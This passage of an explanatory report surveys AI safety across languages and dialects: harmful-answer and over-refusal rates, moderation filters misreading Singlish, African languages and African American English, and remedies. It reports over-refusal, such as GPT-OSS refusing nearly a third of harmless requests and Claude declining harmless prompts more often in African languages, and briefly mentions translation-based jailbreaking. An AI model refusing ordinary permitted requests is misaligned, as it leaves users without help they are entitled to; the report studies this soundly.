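| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Testing only in English would rank Olmo among the safest of these models, although it was the least safe on translated prompts. Llama had the opposite pattern and was weakest in English. GPT-OSS gave almost no harmful answers, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Qwen3.5 did well on both measures, so a model can avoid harmful answers without refusing so many harmless requests.

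The translated requests also varied some details of the originals, so language isn't the only difference between the first two columns. An average over dozens of languages can hide poor results in a few of them. An automatic judge scored all the replies, though two judges from another model family gave results in the same direction on a sample. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some apparent over-refusals may have been reasonable.

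Commercial models have improved too. A 2023 study reported harmful answers to 83% of Kiswahili requests, but *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that translation alone now rarely gets past refusals.

### The cost to people with harmless requests

Most people who write in Thai or Korean aren't asking for anything harmful. For them, safety training matters mainly when it makes an ordinary answer worse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. They compared the answers of four safety-trained models with those of counterparts that lacked the safety behaviour, and had GPT-5 mini choose the more helpful answer. For each language they calculated

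cost = share of comparisons in which the counterpart's answer was more helpful

extra cost = cost in that language − cost in English

If, for example, the counterpart wins 40% of comparisons in English and 55% in Korean, the extra disadvantage for Korean speakers is 15 percentage points. Comparing each model with its own counterpart matters because a model may be worse at Korean with or without safety training.

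Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. In many cases it also gave less protection in those languages. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers but still lost more helpfulness with most of the models. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety behaviour often failed to take effect there.

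Refusals explain only part of this loss. On two of the three sets of questions, the safety-trained models refused about as often as their counterparts, yet the judge still preferred the counterparts' answers more often in other languages than in English. The preferred answers usually covered more ground or gave more practical steps. Counting refusals would not reveal this difference, and a user who sees only one answer cannot tell that something is missing.

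However, over-refusal doesn't always depend on whether a prompt is in English. *TukaBench* found that models refused many harmless prompts, often close to half, with no clear difference between English and African languages, though the African-language prompts got more off-target replies. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, an early version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Qwen and Llama models refused around 22% to 33% in most languages. Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest.

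## Why do filters built for one language misread slang and other languages?

Filters learn to recognise harm from labelled examples. They misread slang and other languages mainly because most of those examples are in standard English or a few other major languages. A filter can flag a harmless message (a false alarm) or let a harmful one through (a miss). In tests from Singapore, several widely used filters missed most of the harmful messages in at least one local language, and a filter trained on local comments did better in Singlish. The evidence on African American English (AAE) is mostly about false alarms, and the best-known studies are several years old.

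### From text to a decision

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government uses in its systems. An OpenAI model first converts a text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A small classifier then turns the embedding into scores between 0 and 1 for six kinds of harm: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. It also produces an overall score for whether the text is unsafe. The filter flags the text if the overall score reaches a threshold, which was 0.5 in the tests.

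Other filters are language models that write out a verdict. One is Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, which labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). Controversial texts count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so switching modes is much like moving a threshold.

Researchers usually combine both kinds of error in a single number, the F1 score:

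F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

If a filter catches 90 of 100 harmful messages and raises five false alarms, its F1 is 180/195, or 92%. A perfect filter scores 100%.

### Where the score goes wrong

The simplest filters look for words on a list. They miss any spelling that isn't on the list, and they flag a listed word even in a joke or a quotation. A word list also removed a lot of AAE from the C4 training collection.

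Trained classifiers learn from labels assigned by people, so they inherit the labellers' mistakes. Someone who doesn't know a dialect may label friendly teasing as abuse or miss an insult that its speakers would recognise. For some words, nobody can choose the right label from the text alone. A reclaimed slur can be affectionate between members of the group it refers to and abusive from an outsider, but a filter that receives only the text gives identical messages the same score, whoever sent them.

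Spelling also affects the score, because an unusual spelling splits into different tokens. Tan and colleagues made five copies of each text in a Singlish test set and randomly changed the capitals, punctuation and spelling in them. The F1 of OpenAI's moderation filter fell from 64.0% to 52.2%, while LionGuard 2's fell only from 87.1% to 85.6%. Random errors are harder to handle than slang in one respect, because slang spellings such as "lil" and "gon" follow patterns that a filter could learn.

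A classifier also can't recover a distinction that the embedding has lost. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on embeddings from different companies. It scored 66.6% in Tamil with OpenAI's embeddings but 3.8% with embeddings from one of Cohere's models, even though the Cohere version scored 61.1% in Singlish.

Developers often make up for missing examples by translating English ones, but translation can change how harmful a text is. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate Singaporean comments into Malay and Tamil, but training on the translations made the filter worse, so they left them out. They suspect the model toned down the abuse or misunderstood the context. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science concluded from its joint test that literal translations of prompts are not enough.

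Translation works better for some purposes, such as producing training data. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained filters for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples, of which 1.47 million were machine translations that kept the labels of the English originals. People who compared a sample of the originals and translations nearly always gave both the same label, with agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.46, so disagreement about what counts as harmful added much more uncertainty than translation did.

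Translated tests can also overstate how well filters trained on translations work. One version of PolyGuard scored 85.0% on Kumar and colleagues' own translated test when trained only on translations, and 64.7% when trained only on real conversations. But on a group of existing test sets, it caught more of the harmful texts when trained on conversations (82.3%) than when trained on translations (79.8%).

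### False alarms in African American English

The classic study of this problem is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Sap and colleagues (2019). They found that in several collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech and abuse, tweets with features of AAE were more likely to carry a label such as "offensive". Classifiers trained on these collections repeated the pattern and flagged AAE tweets as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

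The AAE tweets and the others were about different things, so content could partly explain the difference in flagging. Sap and colleagues' labelling experiment avoids that problem by comparing labels for the same tweets. Annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in AAE were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so the extra "offensive" labels from annotators who weren't told must have come from how they read the dialect.

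Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias Toward African American English*, looked for the features that lead classifiers to flag AAE tweets. Removing swear words reduced the share flagged by roughly 20% to 30%, so swearing doesn't explain most of the flags. The classifiers behaved similarly whichever of four AAE grammar features a tweet contained.

These classifiers are much simpler than today's filters, so the figures may no longer apply. The reports on PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and LionGuard 2 give no separate results for AAE. Zhao and colleagues warn that Qwen3Guard may flag some linguistic or cultural groups disproportionately, because its training labels reflect the assumptions of the people and models that produced them. Deas and colleagues' more recent tests of filters for training data suggest that the problem persists, though most of those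 filters serve a different purpose.

### One threshold, two varieties

A filter that is less accurate in a dialect can both flag more harmless messages and miss more harmful ones in that dialect. Suppose a filter scores 100 harmless and 100 harmful messages in standard English, and the same number of each in a dialect. The figures in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Standard: false alarms | Standard: misses | Dialect: false alarms | Dialect: misses |
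|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 2% | 50% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 30% | 10% | 60% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter raises five times as many false alarms for dialect speakers and misses more than three times as many harmful messages in dialect. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces their false alarms to 10%, but the filter misses 60% of harmful messages. Lowering it to 0.3 reduces the misses to 15% but blocks half of the harmless messages.

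A separate threshold for the dialect wouldn't solve this either. The filter gives many harmless dialect messages a higher score than many harmful ones, perhaps 0.6 for a joke full of slang and 0.4 for a threat in unfamiliar words. Any threshold that lets the joke through also lets the threat through. Blocking fewer harmless messages while catching more harmful ones requires more accurate scores, which only a filter that can interpret the dialect can give.

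Most messages are harmless, so even a filter with a low false alarm rate can flag more harmless messages than harmful ones. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, the invented filter at a threshold of 0.5 catches 90 of them in standard English and raises 495 false alarms. In the dialect, it catches 65 and raises 2,475 false alarms.

The same Qwen3Guard setting can work very differently in two languages. On a set of toxic prompts, switching its largest version from strict to loose mode lowered F1 from 92.1% to 74.8% in English and from 88.4% to 43.5% in Arabic. The model had evidently put many more of the harmful Arabic prompts in its controversial category. Strict mode isn't always better, though. On ToxicChat, an English test with more permissive labels, Zhao and colleagues measured an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode.

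### RabakBench and Singapore's languages

Singaporeans often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, so their language is a hard test for a filter. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench, a test based on this kind of language and named after a local slang word for "extreme". Some of the same researchers worked on LionGuard 2.

They began with Singlish comments from local web forums and rewrote some of them as requests to a chatbot. They also had language models write more examples, both harmful and harmless, that at least one of five existing filters misjudged. A person removed examples that made no sense or didn't fit local usage, leaving 1,341.

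Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples, and the researchers compared the labels from six language models with theirs. The three models that matched the people best then labelled the whole set by majority vote. Their agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Chua and colleagues then needed translations that were as offensive as the originals. Ordinary translation models tend to soften abuse or misread slang, so language professionals agreed on 20 good translations each for Chinese, Malay and Tamil. GPT-4o mini used these as examples when it translated the rest. All four versions therefore contain the same messages with the same labels, so they are easy to compare. However, the Malay and Tamil texts are translated from Singlish, and people who speak those languages at home may write quite differently.

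The table shows F1 scores for seven of the 13 filters.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5% | 0.6% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8% | 53.1% | 52.8% | 46.8% |
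| Perspective API | 37.8% | 50.5% | 24.3% | 1.0% |

OpenAI's moderation filter was similarly weak in Tamil. In an earlier run by Tan and colleagues, it scored 64.0% in Singlish but only 7.4% in Tamil. Scores this close to zero mean a filter let nearly everything through, a much more basic failure than misreading a slang word.

Even the best filters in the table score no higher than a filter that flagged every message. In RabakBench, 76.6% of the messages are harmful. Flagging everything would catch all 1,027 harmful messages, raise 314 false alarms and give an F1 score of 2,054/2,368, or 86.7%. The filters in the table still have some use, since flagging everything would also block every harmless message. But F1 gives false alarms very little weight when most of the messages are harmful.

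For the same reason, a low score must come mostly from misses. Perspective API scored 37.8% in Singlish, so it missed between 70% and 77% of the harmful messages, however many false alarms it raised. OpenAI scored 64.0%, so it missed between 39% and 53%. Qwen3Guard's range is wider, from 15% to 35%, so its score could reflect a fair number of false alarms or hardly any.

Chua and colleagues give an example of a false alarm. Singaporeans sometimes say they want to "jump down MRT track" (the metro rails) when they are only exasperated, and most of the filters flagged this as serious self-harm. A filter that always ignored the phrase would also be wrong, because occasionally somebody means it, and the rest of the message is the only way to tell.

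The comparison between filters isn't entirely fair. Some examples were included in the test because at least one of five filters (OpenAI's, Amazon's, Microsoft's, Llama Guard 3 and the first LionGuard) had misjudged them, which puts those five at a disadvantage. Gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy, had an advantage because the researchers gave it RabakBench's own definitions of harm. The other filters used their makers' definitions, which the researchers could only roughly match to RabakBench's.

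### What local training data added

LionGuard 2 scored 88.1% on RabakBench in Singlish, while the best commercial filter in the same run scored 69.6%. LionGuard 2's classifier has only 0.85 million parameters, takes up 3.2 megabytes and can be retrained on an ordinary processor in under two minutes, though it depends on OpenAI's much larger embedding model.

Its training set contains 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. Tan and colleagues tested how much these comments helped by training the same classifier on different data. Its average F1 was 80.3% with local comments alone, 45.3% with public English datasets alone, and 81.5% with both. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of training text causes much of the misreading. Part of the gap may come from quantity, since the final training set had about six times as many local texts as public English ones.

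LionGuard 2 also had an advantage on RabakBench because the same three language models labelled both its training data and the test, using the same six categories. The filter was therefore scored on the same judgments it had learned to make. On a separate Singaporean hate-speech test, it also scored 98.8% in Singlish, compared with 89.6% for OpenAI's filter. It performed about as well as larger systems on four general English tests, doing better on two and worse on two.

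Local data did not help equally in every language. In Tamil, LionGuard 2 scored 66.6%, below Google's filter (73.4%) and Llama Guard 4 (73.0%). Its training set contained no Tamil except for words that appeared in Singlish comments.

### AfriGuard

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest recent test of filters in African languages. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The chatbot Grok 3 wrote scenarios in English about risks in particular countries, and people from those countries checked them. For each scenario, Grok wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts. One scenario is about fake charities that exploit refugees in the Congolese city of Goma, and its prompts include a harmless question about how to register a charity there and a harmful request for help with the fraud. Google Translate then produced the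 African-language versions, which native speakers corrected.

This pairing makes it harder for a filter to pass the test just by recognising a topic. A filter that flags every mention of refugees and donations will misclassify half of the prompts.

In the first task, a model had to decide whether a prompt's intent was safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the dedicated filters had F1 scores of 53.1% or less in the African languages. This F1 averages the scores for safe and unsafe prompts, and about half the prompts are of each kind, so random guessing would score around 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard more often missed harmful prompts, while the other filters, including PolyGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, more often flagged harmless ones. General-purpose models did much better, and a 9-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages reached 90.6%.

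The second task was to name the type of harm from a list of ten. No dedicated filter averaged more than 33% in the African languages, and the best general models reached only about 55%. Some of this difficulty comes from the task itself, because a single prompt can fit several categories and annotators had to pick the most obvious one. The filters had also learned different lists of categories.

The third task tested chatbots' own replies rather than filters. Azime and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to help with harmful prompts only because their replies were incoherent, as earlier tests in low-resource languages had also shown. They trained a detector to separate real refusals from other replies automatically. It scored over 90% in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70%.

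Tests to choose a model for judging the replies also revealed false alarms in a current system. Even after repeated attempts, Claude Fable 5 failed or declined to judge 12 of 350 harmless prompts in English (3.4%) and 40 of 370 in African languages (10.8%). Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol judged all of the harmless prompts. Claude's false alarms were about three times as common in the African languages as in English, though the numbers are small and the replies it had to judge may have contributed.

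The filters that Azime and colleagues trained have 270 million parameters and were competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger. This supports the Singaporean finding that a small filter trained on suitable data can match a large one that wasn't. However, the test favours the small filters because its data was produced by the same procedure as their training data. The researchers asked Grok for "benign" prompts and "highly dangerous or illegal" ones, so the test probably has few borderline cases.

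AfriGuard's annotators for Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu agreed every time on whether a prompt was safe, partly because Azime and colleagues had asked annotators to review their work in any language where agreement was low. Real messages are rarely so clear, as the much lower agreement among PolyGuard's annotators suggests. AfriGuard also reports no results for slang, regional dialects or code-mixing within its ten languages, and prompts that began as English are unlikely to contain much of any of these.

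### What a list of languages covers

A developer choosing a filter usually checks how many languages it supports. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of filters in Polish, lists eight for Llama Guard: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Other filters have longer lists, but these include little information about dialects.

| Filter | Languages claimed | Training text | Tests of dialect or code-mixing |
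|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | English, Chinese, Malay, some Tamil | Mostly Singaporean comments | Singlish |
| AfriGuard's filters | Ten African languages and English | Model-written prompts, translated and corrected | None reported |
| PolyGuard | 17 | Mostly machine translations | Code-mixed test sets |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 "languages and dialects" | 94% in 13 languages | None in its own report |

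Qwen3Guard's figure of 119 languages is by far the largest, but Chinese and English make up almost half of its 1.19 million training examples. All the languages outside the top 13 share 5.6%, an average of about 630 examples each, and many may have none. For those with none, the filter relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned in pretraining. Its 83.3% in Tamil on RabakBench suggests this can work quite well. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts in about 40 languages, so most of the 119 have no published score to support the claim.

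PolyGuard covers 17 languages but none of the ten in AfriGuard, which helps explain its false alarms in those languages. On RabakBench, PolyGuard's smallest version scored 75.7% in Chinese, which is one of its 17 languages, but averaged only about 44% across Singlish, Malay and Tamil.

When researchers mixed several languages into one set of English prompts, F1 fell from 94.1% to 88.6% for one version of PolyGuard and from 82.8% to 74.2% for OpenAI's filter, while Llama Guard 3 hardly changed. In a second set, the same version of PolyGuard scored 87.9% in English, 85.1% on code-mixed text and 83.0% on full translations. Kumar and colleagues found that most of the other filters also scored higher on the code-mixed text than on the translations, probably because it kept some English words they could recognise. Researchers constructed both sets, so neither shows how filters handle the Hindi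 that Grok's users wrote in Latin letters in 2025.

Filters can do poorly in Singlish even though English is on all of these lists. On RabakBench, Qwen3Guard scored lower on the original Singlish messages than on the same messages translated into Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Llama Guard 4 scored 13 points lower in Singlish than in Tamil, which isn't among the eight languages listed for Llama Guard. The translations may have replaced some slang with plainer words, and either filter may simply flag more messages in Tamil.

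## What do dialect speakers want, and what can developers change?

Many speakers of African American English (AAE) want to choose whether a chatbot writes AAE to them, and they generally prefer standard English for formal tasks. In one experiment, AAE speakers trusted an assistant slightly less when it used AAE without being asked. Developers can still make chatbots better at understanding a dialect and fairer to its speakers without having the chatbots use it.

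### An assistant that speaks the user's language

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rely more on an assistant that uses their own dialect or slang. The study included 498 Black Americans who use AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ people who use queer slang, which draws heavily on AAE. Each person watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An assistant offered suggestions in standard English for one video and in AAE or queer slang for the other.

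The suggestions contained friendly, moderately confident phrases but no answer, so participants had only the wording to judge by when they chose whether to use the assistant's response or work out the answer themselves. The researchers measured reliance as the share of suggestions each participant accepted. Afterwards, participants rated each assistant and said which they preferred.

The figures in the table are effect sizes, meaning the average difference between the two assistants divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

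| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher for standard English (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Trust | Higher for standard English (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard English (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower for standard English (0.21) | Lower for standard English (0.25) |
| Sense of a social presence | No clear difference | Higher for slang (0.23) |
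| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No clear difference |

The paper's abstract suggests that both groups relied more on the standard assistant, but for queer slang speakers the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). The results cover only the 399 AAE speakers and 406 queer slang speakers who recognised their own variety in the assistant's wording, so the AAE speakers' lower ratings don't come from people who failed to recognise the AAE.

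The two groups differed more sharply in their comments. About 32% of the queer slang group's comments were positive about the slang assistant ("I enjoy being called diva!"), compared with 4% of the AAE group's comments about the AAE assistant. One AAE speaker said the AAE assistant "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another disliked the idea of such an AI, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. Some AAE speakers did enjoy it, and a few criticised AAE itself as improper English.

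Basoah and colleagues suggest that AAE speakers may feel the assistant is claiming an identity it cannot have. People usually learn AAE from family as children, but most pick up queer slang later. The way the researchers produced the suggestions may also have contributed, since GPT-4 worked from real examples of AAE but imitated entertainers such as RuPaul for the slang. People may enjoy a performance they would not want from an everyday assistant.

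The participants read questions in standard English, and an assistant then addressed them in AAE. They never wrote to it in AAE, so the experiment gives little evidence about a chatbot that replies in AAE to someone who has just used the dialect. Higher reliance isn't necessarily better, since nobody could tell whether the suggestions were right.

### When Black Americans want AAE

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans who knew AAE what they would want in several situations. These included an assistant for work or personal tasks, a customer service chatbot, an online teacher, and software that completes emails or text messages. For each, participants could choose standard English, AAE, automatic matching of the user's language, a setting that lets the user switch, or no preference.

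Most answers favoured either standard English or the setting. Participants preferred standard English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages. This makes sense because users send autocompleted text as their own, and a switch to standard English would change how they sound to a friend. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites separate research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

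The survey is compatible with the experiment, because participants in both preferred standard English for formal or practical tasks, and those in the experiment couldn't choose the language. However, it is easy to approve of a language setting in a survey, and people who want one may rarely use it.

Dialect speakers who want a chatbot to reply in standard English may still want to write in their own dialect. Sandoval and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers found it frustrating and alienating to have to change how they spoke before technology understood them.

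### How good is the dialect that models write?

Short passages of model-written AAE can sound convincing, at least when the model has real examples to follow. Sandoval and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral continue excerpts from tweets and from interviews with Black Americans. A separate group of 228 Black Americans rated the models' continuations and the original ones from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), without knowing which ones the models had written.

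For the interviews, raters agreed more strongly that GPT-4o mini's text contained AAE features (1.18) than that the real speech did (0.18). They also thought it sounded more like something a Black American would say (1.01 against 0.39). Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as real speech, but scores this much higher could also mean that the models exaggerated. The researchers say that some speakers might find it excessive.

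Raters didn't find most of the models' AAE mocking. The exception was Llama's continuations of tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the real tweets. Individual replies could also be worse than the average. In one that a rater found strongly mocking, Mixtral spelt "to" as "tuh" and "that" as "dat" throughout. Without real examples to follow, all three models sometimes refused, ignored the instruction or lost track of the conversation.

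Dunlap and McCoy counted grammatical features instead of asking for impressions. They had GPT-4o mini and two other small models write thousands of tweets in AAE, then compared these tweets with real ones. The table shows how often each feature appeared per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | Real tweets | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double negatives | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
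| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| "Done" for a finished action ("I done lost my wallet") | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

Each model distorted AAE in its own way. Llama used "ain't" nearly four times as often as people did but hardly ever used the habitual "be", while GPT-4o mini used "be" twice as often as people did and "ain't" half as often. The models also tended to use these features with different subjects than people did. Someone reading a single tweet would probably not notice these differences, so a model can do well in Sandoval and colleagues' test and badly in this one.

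Dunlap and McCoy also counted missing forms of "is", but that result is less reliable. Their program classified 96% of the test sentences correctly, yet only about 3.5% of sentences in the interviews they studied had the feature, so a program that never detected it would have done about as well. Their program also listed "me" and "him" among the most common subjects, which suggests it counted phrases such as "made me happy".

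The content was also a problem. When the models wrote life stories as African Americans, the stories often included absent fathers, poverty and violence, with basketball or the army as a way out. Some also included pride in Black history or mentoring young people. Dunlap and McCoy read only ten stories per model. The prompt for these stories named the speaker's race and city but not the dialect, so the stereotypes probably came more from the stated race than from AAE. The tweets, whose prompt asked for AAE, had few such problems.

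Models can also confuse neighbouring varieties. Ugwuanyi recounts how the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The model exaggerated the local features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. A Nigerian academic would normally write an abstract in Nigerian Standard English, so the model got both the variety and the register wrong. This is a single example, but it resembles the exaggerated Singlish in Fleisig and colleagues' study.

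### Understanding, fairness and speaking

Developers can work separately on how well a chatbot understands a dialect, how fairly it treats the dialect's speakers and whether it replies in the dialect. When someone writes "My lil brother be late for school", a chatbot that understands AAE interprets this to mean that the brother is regularly late. A fair chatbot gives the same advice it would give to a standard English speaker. It can do both while replying in standard English.

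The preferences above are mainly about how a chatbot writes. A user who doesn't want a chatbot to write in AAE is still worse off if it misinterprets their question. Imitating a dialect also carries risks, such as caricature, that understanding it better does not.

Dunlap and McCoy suggest that a model's ability to reproduce a dialect is probably related to its ability to understand it. Even if so, that doesn't settle how a chatbot should write by default. In Kou and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 7B could write AAE on request but rarely did so otherwise. A developer could therefore train a model on AAE to help it understand the dialect and still have it answer in standard English unless the user asks for something else.

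Developers can't separate understanding a dialect from writing it when their tool works on the user's own words. A chatbot that edits a poem or completes a text message in AAE has to write good AAE, or it will change the user's voice.

### Six possible remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main aim | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt in standard English | The text the model answers | Understanding | Extra processing; lost meaning or tone |
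| Add instructions to the system prompt | The model's behaviour in one product | Any of the three | Cheap, but effects vary |
| Train on more dialect text | The model itself | Understanding and speaking | Scarce text; speakers' consent |
| Add safety examples in many styles | Refusals or filter scores | Fairness | May cause more refusals of harmless slang |
| Steer the model's internal activity | The model's state as it runs | Mostly speaking | Needs access to the model's internals |
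| Have native speakers write and judge tests | What the developer can detect | Any of the three | Speakers' time and pay |

Rewriting prompts in standard English is the change with the most direct evidence on accuracy. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both a dialect expert and a privacy expert. The dialect expert used short notes on the user's dialect to rewrite the question in standard English, and the privacy expert answered it from the text of a company's privacy policy. The dialect expert then compared the answer with the user's original question and could send it back for revision up to twice.

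The table shows F1 scores for GPT-4o mini on a set of questions about mobile apps. The last column is the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six varieties of English.

| Method | Standard English | Rural AAE | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 39.4% | 34.4% | 9.3 |
| Question with worked examples | 60.5% | 57.3% | 5.8 |
| Rewriting and checking | 60.1% | 58.8% | 2.5 |
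| Rewriting, checking and worked examples | 61.1% | 59.5% | 1.9 |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 39.4% to 60.1%, is for standard English, where there was no dialect to translate. Most of the improvement must therefore come from other parts of the system, such as the expert role or the second check of each answer. Worked examples alone improved standard English just as much. Better evidence for rewriting is the smaller gap between standard English and dialect, which fell from 5.8 points with worked examples to 2.5 with rewriting and checking.

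The checking step changed about 230 of every 1,000 answers, correcting roughly 146 errors and introducing 55 new ones. It requires at least three model calls per question instead of one, so answers cost more and take longer.

Prompts from dialect speakers would probably be harder to rewrite. Klisura and colleagues used rules to turn standard questions into dialect, so their system only had to undo those rules. Real speakers also change whole phrases. In Lin and colleagues' study, restating speakers' problems in standard English only partly helped.

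### Does rewriting erase the user's voice?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that translating a prompt erases the dialect and leaves the model's bias against it unchanged. Klisura and colleagues partly accept this criticism, acknowledging that translation into standard English may reinforce dominant norms. They call for openness about when a system translates prompts and for users to have a say.

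Their system, however, rewrites the question internally and leaves the user's message as written. Someone who wants to know whether an app sells their data may care more about getting a correct answer than about which wording the model processed. For that purpose, better accuracy is a good reply to the objection.

Translating a prompt into standard English first is a much weaker solution when the wording carries meaning. A careless translation could turn "be late" into "is late", or remove slang that shows how much pain a patient is in. Keeping the original alongside the translation, as Klisura and colleagues did for the checking step, reduces this risk. For editing and creative writing, translating first defeats the purpose of the request.

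### Changing the instructions or the model

Developers can add instructions to the system prompt with almost no effort, but the effect depends on the instruction. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, telling ChatGPT to match the sender's dialect increased stereotyping in its replies. Notes about grammar look more promising. In Klisura and colleagues' system, they raised the average score of the first answer from 52.1% to 57.7%, although the difference was less than one point after checking. The system also needs to know which dialect the user writes in to use these notes, and a wrong guess could do harm.

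Training on more dialect would address the shortage at its source. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested a version of this that takes little compute, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. After LoRA training on real AAE tweets, six models chose the AAE ending to an AAE opening more often, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Steering, which requires no training, outperformed LoRA by 8 to 15 points on every model. Prompting did worse than steering on every measure of bias.

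This comparison doesn't show that steering is better than training in general, because the LoRA training used only a few thousand pairs of texts and a developer could train on far more. But good AAE text is scarce, and collecting it raises a question of consent. Dunlap and McCoy point to concerns that AI companies build on Black artists' work without credit or payment, and they leave open whether developers should build systems that produce AAE at all.

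Steering also raised the share of tweets that got the same sentiment label in AAE and standard English, which is closer to a measure of understanding. The share rose by 4 to 14 percentage points with steering and by at most 5 with LoRA. Even after steering, no model gave matching labels to more than 86% of the tweets.

However, steering makes a model more likely to continue AAE with AAE, which many users of an ordinary assistant may not want. It suits text-message autocomplete much better than the video quiz, where AAE speakers preferred standard English. A developer could limit steering to tasks that continue or edit the user's writing. Outside researchers can only steer models whose internals they can access, and anyone who reversed the steering direction could make the bias worse.

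Safety examples in many styles would help models refuse harmful requests that they understand but haven't learned to refuse. The examples should include harmless requests in the same slang, or the model may learn to treat the slang itself as a warning sign. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Extra safety training in some languages has reduced unsafe answers in others, and local comments greatly improved Singapore's filter, but neither result shows how AAE examples would change a model's answers.

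### Tests by native speakers

Developers need tests to tell whether any of these remedies worked. The *DiaLLM* experiments showed that automatic counts of dialect features are a poor substitute for such tests.

Native speakers can check both the test material and the replies. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three AAE speakers reviewed 2,000 tweets and their translations. All three agreed in 91% of cases about whether the standard English version kept the meaning, but in only 80% about whether AAE translated back from standard English sounded natural. Naturalness depends partly on region and taste, and none of the three came from the South, so developers need a larger and more varied group to judge it.

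This need not be expensive. Sandoval and colleagues paid two and a half times the US federal minimum wage, or about $18 an hour. If three speakers each spent two minutes on every reply in a set of 1,000, the work would take 100 hours and cost about $1,800 at that rate, not including recruitment and analysis.

### What developers' rules say about tone

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. An earlier version had a section called "Be approachable", which, according to OpenAI's summary, explained the warm and empathetic default style and how it could be adapted.

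The 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec leaves more to the model's judgment. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it retires much of the detailed style guidance. The new version adds a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want, and defaults on following relevant social norms and supporting people's ability to choose for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

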